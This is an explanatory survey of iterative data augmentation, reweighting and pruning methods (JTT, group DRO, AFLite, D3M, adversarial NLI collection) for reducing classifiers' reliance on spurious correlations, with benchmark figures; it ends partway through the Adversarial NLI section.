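# Iterative data augmentation to reduce reliance on spurious correlations

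## What a shortcut is and how changing the data in rounds is meant to remove it

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. If an irrelevant property of those examples is correlated with the label, the classifier often learns to rely on that property, and then fails on inputs where the correlation doesn't hold. Iterative data augmentation is meant to fix this by changing the training set in rounds. In each round, someone trains a model, finds out where it relies on the irrelevant property, adds, reweights or removes examples so that the property stops predicting the label, and trains again.

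Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the usual test case, a collection of images called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set about 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the count for each combination:

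| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that looks only at the background, answering "waterbird" when it finds water and "landbird" otherwise, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It gets all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land wrong.

The bird is the *core feature*, the property of the input that is meant to decide the label. The background is a *shortcut*, which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so when the model is used. The statistical link between the shortcut and the label in the training data is a *spurious correlation*. Examples with the same label and the same shortcut value form a *group*, so Waterbirds has four groups. The groups of 184 and 56 examples are its *minority groups*, which are rare because their shortcut does not match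 the label.

Other names for this failure include simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities using these names mostly cite only their own work. They also describe a less artificial case, in which a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays based its answers on markers that differed between hospitals.

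*Standard training*, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1),y_1)+\ell(f_\theta(x_2),y_2)+\dots+\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)}{n}.$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is that input's label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch between the two. Groups appear nowhere in this formula. *Worst-group accuracy* brings them back in at the time of measurement. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on,

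$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i],$$

with $n_g$ the number of test examples in group $g$ and $\hat y_i$ the label the model predicts. The background-only model scores 95% on average and 0 on this measure.

Real networks fall in between. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found that a network after standard training had an accuracy of 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. So it had learned a good deal about birds, but still misclassified roughly one in four when the background didn't match the bird.

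The average of those four numbers depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, which gives the 97.3% that Liu and colleagues report. But the test set is much more balanced. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on discovering groups automatically, lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. If every test image counts equally, the same network gets about 86%. The background-only model would get 50%, below the 78% that a model would get by always answering "landbird".

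The baseline also varies between papers. For standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, Liu and colleagues report 72.6% and *ExMap* reports 76.8%. Training length, regularisation and the rule for picking the final model all affect this figure, so a method's gain means little unless the baseline comes from the same experiment.

### Why standard training learns the shortcut

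Using the shortcut is sometimes the best way to lower the average loss. Alavi (2026) shows this in *Peel, Don't Whack* for a linear model whose features are independent of one another once the label is known. The best such model gives a feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ an influence of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A core feature that is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 and a shortcut that is right 95% of the time gets 2.9, so the model follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree.

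That account does not apply to Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label and a model could in principle reach zero loss while ignoring the background. At least two other mechanisms are involved.

One is speed, since networks fit easy features first. An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues illustrates this, though they ran it for another purpose. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, their network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, very close to what a model using only the background would score. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%.

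In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) propose a theory of the order in which a network learns features. They split what the network learns into separate directions, each with a number $\lambda$. The remaining error along a direction shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the network learns directions with larger $\lambda$ faster. In linear networks, directions that belong to large clusters of similar examples have large $\lambda$, and in a biased training set the shortcut defines the large clusters. In a small nonlinear network on Waterbirds, they found that the features with the largest $\lambda$ relied on the background.

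Speed alone would only delay the core feature. The other mechanism concerns where training ends up. If some linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent drifts towards the *max-margin* solution, meaning the one with the smallest weights that still keeps every example a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show what this does in an example with 300 input coordinates:

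- The first coordinate is the shortcut. It is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of training examples.
- The second is the core feature, +1 or −1, and always equals the label.
- The other 298 are random noise.

A model that used only the second coordinate, the core feature, would never make a mistake. The model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It relied on the shortcut because a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut moves an example as far from the boundary as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The shortcut points the wrong way on about a hundred training examples, and the model gets those right by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new data.

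In Alavi's version, the core feature and all the shortcuts predict the training labels perfectly, and each of them gets a max-margin weight proportional to its magnitude.

Puli and colleagues conclude that the loss function causes the reliance on shortcuts, and they propose replacements that discourage uneven margins. Lim and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They show for linear networks that the boundary can still tilt towards the shortcut when a penalty controls the margin, because examples within a cluster vary. In their formula, a feature's final influence also grows with the share of the training set that supports it. Both groups reason mainly from linear models, supported by experiments on larger networks, so it is still unclear how much each mechanism matters in a deep network. The case for changing the data does not depend on the answer. In Alavi's model, the weight on the shortcut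 drops to exactly zero once every training input is an edited copy in which the shortcut varies at random. If unedited inputs stay in the mix and the core feature is imperfect, the weight shrinks but does not reach zero.

### The loop

A *round* is one pass through the following steps, up to the decision to go again.

1. **Train** a model on the current training set.
2. **Find its failures.** One can collect held-out images that the model gets wrong, or swap the background of an image and see whether the output moves.
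3. **Select** what to work on. A *selection rule* decides which examples, edits or shortcuts the round will use. A common one takes the *error set*, all the training examples that the first model misclassifies.
4. **Obtain or make examples.** This can mean counting existing examples more heavily, collecting new ones, or making *counterfactual examples*: copies with one feature changed, such as the same gull moved from the sea to a forest. The label changes only if the changed feature is the core feature.
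5. **Check the labels.** A *validator*, either a person or another model, decides whether each new example carries the right label. Suppose an image editor paints over the gull along with the sea, and the validator still passes the picture as a waterbird. That is a *false accept*.
6. **Retrain** on the changed data, either the whole network or only its last layer.
7. **Measure** worst-group accuracy, and average accuracy beside it, on examples that played no part in the earlier steps.
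8. **Stop or repeat.** With several shortcuts in the data, removing one can increase reliance on another, which is a main reason to go round again.

Alavi's procedure, PEEL, includes nearly all of these steps. It tries candidate edits such as background replacement, ranks them by how far they move the model's output, audits a sample of the edits the validator accepted, and retrains. It stops when no candidate moves the output significantly more than edits known to be irrelevant. Many better-known methods run only one round. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains a model, upweights the training examples it misclassified, and trains the final model, so its main results cannot show whether a third or fourth round would help.

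### Reweight what is there, or get something new

Before any of this, someone has to find out whether the training data contain counterexamples to the shortcut, and roughly how many. The Waterbirds training set contains 240. A random sample of 500 training images would include about six waterbirds on land, which is enough to show that the group exists if someone already suspects that the background is a shortcut.

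If the data contains some counterexamples, the easiest approach is to make them count for more in training. LaBonte and colleagues explain why this can work without new images. They start from the hypothesis that a network that relies on a shortcut has usually learned the core feature too, but gives it too little weight in the last layer.

The arithmetic gets uncomfortable quickly, though. To give the 56 waterbirds on land the same total weight as the 3,498 landbirds on land, each photograph has to count about 62 times. Cutting every group down to the size of the smallest leaves 224 images out of 4,795. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under harsher conditions, with little data and a very strong correlation in the validation set as well. There were then too few minority examples to tune the methods reliably. The most consistent performer was one that adds counterfactual images,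 counterfactual knowledge distillation. (Bender is also one of its inventors, which is a reason to want the comparison repeated by someone else.)

Reweighting can't help when the data contains no counterexamples, because there are none to give more weight. Definitions differ on whether a correlation without counterexamples counts as spurious. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the irrelevant attribute to occur with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that a perfect correlation can still be spurious. This seems right, since if a hospital stamps every positive scan and no others, the stamp matches the label perfectly but is still irrelevant to the diagnosis.

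When the correlation is perfect, the data cannot show which feature is the shortcut. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, a model can fit the data equally well by classifying the bird or the background. Telling them apart requires outside information, either newly collected examples or edits known not to change the label. LaBonte and colleagues note that methods designed for perfect correlations underperform when some counterexamples exist, so these methods are not a safe default.

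### The recurring test sets, and group DRO

Six test sets come up again and again in this literature.

- **Waterbirds**: waterbird or landbird, with the background as the shortcut.
- **CelebA**: photographs of celebrities, blond or not, with gender as the shortcut. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.
- **MultiNLI**: pairs of sentences, where the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which mostly accompanies contradictions.
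- **CivilComments**: online comments, toxic or not, with mentions of demographic identities as the shortcut. Some papers score it on four groups and others on sixteen overlapping ones, so their figures are not comparable.
- **UrbanCars**: city cars or country cars, with two shortcuts at once, the background and a second object in the picture. In training the object matches the car 95% of the time, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026).
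- **Spawrious**: dog breeds on different backgrounds, in six datasets of graded difficulty. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes some as pairing backgrounds and breeds one to one and others as many to many.

The Waterbirds validation set has 599 counterexamples, more than twice as many as the training set, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds within each class. This gives any method that tunes or retrains on the validation set an advantage it would not have in a real project.

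The usual point of comparison is group distributionally robust optimisation, or *group DRO*, which uses the group label of every training example to minimise the average loss of the worst group instead of the overall average. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison on Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Liu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound for methods without those labels, but LaBonte and colleagues exceeded that result, reaching 93.0% on Waterbirds without group labels for training. They did use that balanced validation set, including its group labels for choosing settings.

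Group DRO can fail even when every training example has a group label. A large network can fit all its training examples almost perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve. On CelebA, with ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy from both standard training and group DRO. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every training example, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%.

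## Reweighting or removing examples already in the training set

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and most real datasets don't have these labels. Without them, one can use a first model's mistakes to guess which training examples are counterexamples to the shortcut, and give those examples more weight. One can also delete the examples that teach the shortcut.

### Just Train Twice

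Liu and colleagues proposed Just Train Twice (JTT), which has four steps:

1. Train a first model by standard training, but stop after $T$ passes through the data.
2. Collect this model's error set $E$, its mistakes on the training data.
3. Copy each example in $E$ so that it appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times in the training set. All other examples stay in once.
4. Train a second model on the enlarged set, again by standard training.

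The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is the *upweight factor*. A factor of 1 gives standard training. JTT ends there, after a single round.

Training of the first model has to stop early because a large network eventually fits nearly all its training examples, which would leave the error set almost empty. If training stops too early, we can learn little about the shortcut from the model's mistakes. On Waterbirds, values of $T$ between 40 and 60 worked well, and results were worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and the upweight factor using a validation set with group labels, so JTT still needs some group labels.

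In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 images, 50 come from minority groups. The first model misclassifies 40 of these 50 and 20 of the other 950. Upweighting the misclassified images by a factor of 20 gives the minority images a total weight of 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 and the others 20 × 20 + 930 = 1,330. The minority share of the training weight rises from 5% to 810/2,140, or about 38%. A factor of 100 would raise it to 58%, but the 20 misclassified majority images, some of which may be mislabeled, would then account for 29% of the training weight.

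On Waterbirds, more than half of the actual error set came from a majority group, waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues checked the set afterwards using the group labels. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Together with their figures for the other groups, this implies an error set of roughly 260 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassified the waterbirds on water because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images.

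Upweighting them still helps. Before reweighting, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background. Upweighting the estimated error set by the factor of 100 that Liu and colleagues used changes these shares to about 67% and 56%. The background then predicts the label only weakly, although the method never used background labels in training.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

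| | $T$ | $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 72.6 (97.3) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 47.2 (95.6) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.9 (82.4) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 57.4 (92.6) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) |

On average, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Across four datasets, it closed a mean of 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, but this varied widely, from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments.

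The CivilComments result looks less impressive because upweighting the error set mostly rebalanced the two labels. Toxic comments appeared in the error set about 8.5 times as often as in the training data, almost regardless of which identity they mentioned, while non-toxic comments appeared less than a tenth as often, so the error set was nearly all toxic comments. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. On MultiNLI, the error set selected only weakly for the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, which made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set.

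Other researchers have had mixed results with JTT. Alavi trained the first model for a single pass because the published schedule required too much compute, and got a worst-group accuracy of 80.6% on Waterbirds. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) reports 63.6% on the same dataset, 23 points below the original figure, although its numbers for CelebA and MultiNLI match the original closely.

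### Recomputing the weights during training

JTT looks for errors once and then keeps the weights fixed. An obvious alternative is to keep adjusting them as the model learns.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) train two networks side by side. They push the first towards the shortcut, then weight the training examples for the second according to how difficult they are for the first. They began with an experiment on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a training set in which 99% of the images showed the digit in its usual colour. A network trained to predict the digit reached only 50.3% accuracy on balanced test images, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. But when the task was to predict the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, the network reached 99.97%. So a correlated feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than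 the core feature. In the harmful case, the loss on examples that fit the shortcut fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on the counterexamples rose at first and fell only later.

The first network, $f_B$, exaggerates this early preference. Its loss on an example is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so training gives more weight to examples the network already gets right. At $q=0.5$, the multiplier is three times as large for an example with $p=0.9$ as for one with $p=0.1$.

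The second network, $f_D$, is the one to keep. It trains at the same time on the same examples, each with the weight

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)},$$

where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $f_B$ gives the correct label of a gull in a forest a probability of 0.1 and $f_D$ gives it 0.5. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.77. For a gull at sea, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09. The weights change with every batch, so the method has no separate rounds.

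When 99.5% of the training examples fit the shortcut, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4% for Colored MNIST and from 17.9% to 31.7% for Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the shortcut is a type of image corruption. Group DRO reached 59.7% and 29.3% in the same tests, even though it used the shortcut labels. These figures are averages over all combinations of label and shortcut, so they are not comparable with worst-group accuracies.

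The other method, CVaR DRO, has no second network. CVaR stands for *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance. The method minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss:

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_i q_i=1.$$

If $\alpha$ is close to the share of the smallest group, the result is an upper bound on the loss of every group, however the groups are defined. This makes the method conservative, because it guards against high loss on every subset of that size, including subsets of no practical interest.

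In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, JTT had higher worst-group accuracy than CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure on all four datasets. CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure reached 75.9% and 78.0%, respectively, on Waterbirds, 64.4% and 77.2% on CelebA, 68.0% and 70.2% on MultiNLI, and 60.5% and 58.8% on CivilComments.

Liu and colleagues think JTT outperforms CVaR DRO largely because it upweights a fixed set of examples. They tracked which examples CVaR DRO upweighted on Waterbirds and found that it switched back and forth between the worst group and the others. It sometimes upweighted as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, whereas JTT's set included nearly 90% of them throughout. A plausible explanation is that once the model learns the minority examples, their loss falls and CVaR DRO stops upweighting them, so the model drifts back towards the shortcut until their loss rises again.

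To test this, Liu and colleagues extended JTT beyond two rounds by replacing the error set every $K$ passes with the second model's current mistakes. The final training on Waterbirds ran for up to 300 passes, so $K=50$ allows about five replacements.

| Error set replaced | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| every 10 passes | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| every 20 passes | 72.1% | 86.3% |
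| every 30 passes | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| every 50 passes | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| never | 86.7% | 93.3% |

They conclude that holding the error set fixed "appears to be critical", but the table supports a weaker claim. Replacing the set frequently did harm, but replacing it every 30 or 50 passes did as well as keeping it fixed, or slightly better. The model seems to need time to learn from one selection before the next. The test covers one dataset and reports no measure of spread, so the 1.9-point lead at $K=50$ could be chance. Unlike in the full loop, the second model continued training after each replacement instead of starting again.

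### Filtering out predictable examples

Deleting examples can also break the correlation. The most thoroughly repeated method of this kind is AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested mainly on SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). SNLI contains 550,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI, and its wording contains shortcuts. A language model given only the second sentence of each pair could still label 72% of the pairs correctly, which should be impossible if the label depends on how the two sentences relate.

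AFLite deletes the pairs whose labels are easy to predict:

1. Train a language model on a random 10% of the data, then set that 10% aside. Use the model to turn every remaining pair into a vector of numbers.
2. Split the remaining pairs at random into a training part of 50,000 and a held-out part. Fit a simple linear classifier to the training part and let it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times.
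3. Give each pair a *predictability score*, the fraction of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, but only pairs that score at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when fewer than 10,000 pairs qualify or the dataset reaches a chosen size.

With these settings, Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI to 92,000 pairs in about 40 passes. The linear classifiers change between passes but the vectors don't, so AFLite never checks whether a network trained on the filtered data has picked up a new shortcut.

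To test robustness, they removed fewer examples, leaving 182,000 pairs, and trained a large language model on those. They tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which overlapping words suggest the wrong answer. The table compares this model with one trained on all the data and one trained on a random subset of the same size.

| HANS category | All 550,000 | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
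|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in both sentences | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Second sentence is a stretch of the first | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

These gains are large, although the last one varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The test includes only pairs for which "entailment" is the wrong answer, so a model that gave that answer less often would also improve. In Alavi's experiments, for example, JTT raised accuracy on that half of HANS from 20.0% to 33.8%, while accuracy on HANS as a whole went from 59.0% to 58.3%. Le Bras and colleagues also have evidence from Adversarial NLI, a separate set of difficult pairs with all three labels. Starting from the filtered data instead of the full data raised accuracy on its three parts by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points. On several other tests, results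 were about the same with the filtered and full data.

They also tested whether repeated filtering helped by comparing AFLite with a version that used one model and one pass to cut SNLI to the same 92,000 pairs. They measured how hard the filtered data was, rather than robustness, so lower accuracy means better filtering. A model trained and tested on the filtered data scored 62.6% after AFLite and 72.1% after the single pass. But the two versions differed in the number of models as well as passes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition.

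AFLite cannot distinguish labels that are easy to predict because of a shortcut from labels that are easy to predict because the example is simple. One valid pair it deleted describes a man in an apron smiling behind a food stand, followed by the statement that a man smiles. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% on the original data to 77.8% on the filtered data, which suggests that the filter removed many such pairs.

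For images, the benefit of filtering was smaller than the harm from losing data. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, down to 40% of its size and tested networks on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier models got wrong. Their best network scored 10.4% after training on the filtered data, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet.

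### Removing the examples that cause minority errors

Jain and colleagues select examples by their estimated effect on the groups where the model does badly. Their method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), estimates $\tau(z)_i$ for each training example $i$ and each validation example $z$. This is the amount by which including $i$ in the training set raises the model's confidence in the correct label of $z$. A negative value means that including $i$ lowers that confidence.

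Training a new network without each example in turn would be too slow. Jain and colleagues instead use TRAK, which compares gradients. If a training step on example $i$ would change the network's parameters in a direction that also helps $z$, $\tau(z)_i$ is positive. They average the estimates over 100 networks, each trained on a random half of the data.

The validation examples have group labels, so the next step averages $\tau$ within each group $g$ to get $\tau(g)_i$. The *group alignment score* of a training example is then

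$$A_i=\frac{\sum_{g}e^{\beta\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g}e^{\beta\ell_g}},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the current loss on group $g$, so groups with a high loss count for more. With $\beta=0$ all groups would count equally, and with a very large $\beta$ only the worst group would count. Jain and colleagues set $\beta=1$, delete every example with a negative score, and retrain.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.5. Their weights are then 21% and 79%. A training image that helps the first group by 0.3 and hurts the second by 0.2 scores 0.21 × 0.3 − 0.79 × 0.2 ≈ −0.09, so the method removes it, even though the first group gains more from it than the second loses.

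The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CelebA-Age asks whether a face is old or young, with gender as the shortcut.

| | CelebA-Age | CelebA (hair) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| D3M without group labels | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Group DRO | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M roughly matched group DRO on three datasets and beat it on Waterbirds, although the group DRO figure there, 72.5%, is far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. On CelebA-Age, D3M did better than cutting all groups to equal size while deleting 2.4 times fewer examples. In the conference version of this work, *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues also compare D3M with deleting examples at random, which did worse. Much of the harm therefore comes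 from a small part of the data, and finding that part is worthwhile. They tested a single round of deletion.

The version without group labels has to infer the groups. For each class, it finds the direction in which the $\tau$ values of all validation examples vary most. Examples at one end of this direction depend on different training data from the rest, and the method treats them as a group. Jain and colleagues set the cut-off so that the group with the lower accuracy contains 35% of the class. They point out that no method can solve this problem in general, because for any imperfect classifier one can define the groups so that worst-group accuracy is zero. Their approach assumes that the model's predictions on the groups of interest depend on different training examples.

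### Removing the hardest examples that contain the shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that very few examples can create a shortcut, depending on which ones they are. They first trained a network on the unaltered images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded its error on each image early in training as a measure of difficulty. Then they drew a line through the centre of 100 images of one class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. At test time they drew the same line on images of a second class and counted how many the new network assigned to the first.

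Almost none of the test images fooled the network when the 100 altered images were the easiest of their class, but nearly all did when the altered images were the hardest. With the easy images, the network relied on the line early in training and later stopped relying on it. A simple explanation is that the network can classify an easy image by the object, so it doesn't keep using the line, but on a hard image the line remains the easiest way to reduce the loss.

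Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern in photographs. They trained a network to tell men from women on CelebA photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network often misclassified women with glasses. Deleting the hardest tenth of the photographs of men with glasses largely fixed this, but deleting up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not help.

In practice, nobody may know which photographs contain the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim found that this matters little when the shortcut is weak, as with these glasses. The men with glasses were spread evenly over easy and hard images, so deleting the hardest images of each class also deleted the harmful ones, and worst-group accuracy rose.

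Whether to delete hard examples, as this advice suggests, or copy them, as JTT does, depends on how strong the shortcut is. On Waterbirds, the background is so helpful that nearly all images that fit it are easy, and the hard images are mostly counterexamples, so deleting them would increase reliance on the background. In the eyeglasses data, an early-stopped model's mistakes did not separate images with the shortcut from images without it, even when half of the men wore glasses, so JTT would have copied harmful examples along with useful ones.

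For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and delete only the hardest examples in the groups that fit the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% with standard training to 90.9% on Waterbirds, and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 77.7%. On Waterbirds they also cut the two classes to the same size, which means deleting at least 2,569 of the 3,682 landbirds. This is far more than a few key examples, and some of the gain may come from the balanced classes.

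In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that algorithms that delete training data to save computation can produce highly biased classifiers.

Deletion also has to come before training. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), networks that had learned a shortcut during 70 passes through the full data were trained for another 70 passes without the examples that contained it. On all three datasets, they relied on the shortcut about as much as before. A method that estimates the effect of deletion and directly adjusts the network also failed. This is probably because the remaining examples do not contain the shortcut, so training on them does not penalise the network for using it. D3M avoids this problem by training a new model on the reduced data.

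### When the minority groups are nearly empty

All these methods redistribute weight among existing examples, but some groups may have no examples. Groups can easily be empty when there are several shortcuts. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint stripe pattern. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of the images, independently of the others. On average, about 1,370 images have exactly one shortcut that disagrees with the label, 108 have two and 4 have three. The expected number with all four is 0.05, so that group is almost certainly empty.

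| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0% |
| JTT | 0.2% |
| Group DRO | 34.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 43.6% |
| Training on edited copies in which all four shortcuts vary | 70.9% |

A model that uses only the animal can reach about 73% accuracy, so training on the edited copies came close to the limit. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had group labels, and probably benefited from images in which only one or two shortcuts disagree. JTT had to rely on the first model's errors instead. Its score may partly reflect its settings, since Alavi did not tune the competing methods on the standard benchmarks and got worse results with JTT there than Liu and colleagues did. Even with better settings, though, JTT could not add weight to a group that has no images in the training set.

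Alavi's results on the many-to-many version of Spawrious support the same conclusion. Each dog breed appears in two locations in training and in different ones at test time, so the training data contains no counterexamples of the kind the test requires. After standard training, the network made at most five errors per class on held-out images from the training locations, so an error set would contain few examples. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 26.6%, below the 34.1% of standard training.

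## Asking people to write examples that fool the current model

If the training set has too few counterexamples to a shortcut, someone has to supply new ones. One way is to pay people to write examples that the current model gets wrong. Researchers call this *adversarial data collection*, or *dynamic* adversarial data collection if they keep retraining the model as the writing goes on. A typical round has five steps:

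1. A writer receives a text and writes an example about it with a particular label.
2. The current model classifies the example, and the writer sees the prediction straight away. If the model was right, the writer can try again.
3. Other people, acting as validators, label the example.
4. The writer earns a bonus if the example fooled the model and the validators confirmed its label.
5. The researchers add the new examples to the training set, retrain the model and give the writers the new version.

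Without the validators, the easiest way to earn the bonus would be to submit examples with wrong labels.

Like Just Train Twice, this method looks for the model's mistakes, but it isn't limited to existing data because people write new examples. The writers don't need to know what the shortcut is. If they notice that a certain trick works, they can keep using it until a retrained model gets those examples right. But a model can also fail because an example is difficult, so an example that fools it is not necessarily a counterexample to a shortcut.

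### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

Much of the evidence comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), the task in SNLI and MultiNLI. Each example is a *premise* followed by a *hypothesis*. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if it conflicts with the premise, and *neutral* otherwise.

The shortcuts come from the way people wrote the data. Crowd workers received a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit them. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, which explains the negation shortcut. Hypotheses that repeat most of the premise's words also tend to be entailments, which is the shortcut HANS tests.

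Suppose the premise says that Maria was alone in the room, and the hypothesis says that nobody else was there. The hypothesis follows, but a model that relies on negation words would answer "contradiction". A writer who came up with this pair would earn the bonus, and adding it to the training set would slightly weaken the correlation. (Counterfactual rewriting, which edits existing pairs to the same end, is a separate method.)

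### Three rounds: Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this procedure to collect about 163,000 training examples in three rounds. Writers received a short passage and one of the three labels, and saw the probability the model gave to each label. They had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in the later ones. Two validators checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third broke ties. The test sets contain only examples that fooled the model and passed this check. The training sets also include the failed attempts, whose labels nobody checked.

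The models were two language models, BERT and the stronger RoBERTa. In the second and third rounds, writers faced several RoBERTa models, alternated at random, so that they would not exploit the quirks of just one.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | the same, FEVER and round 1 | the same and round 2 |
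| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Mean number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Examples that fooled the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
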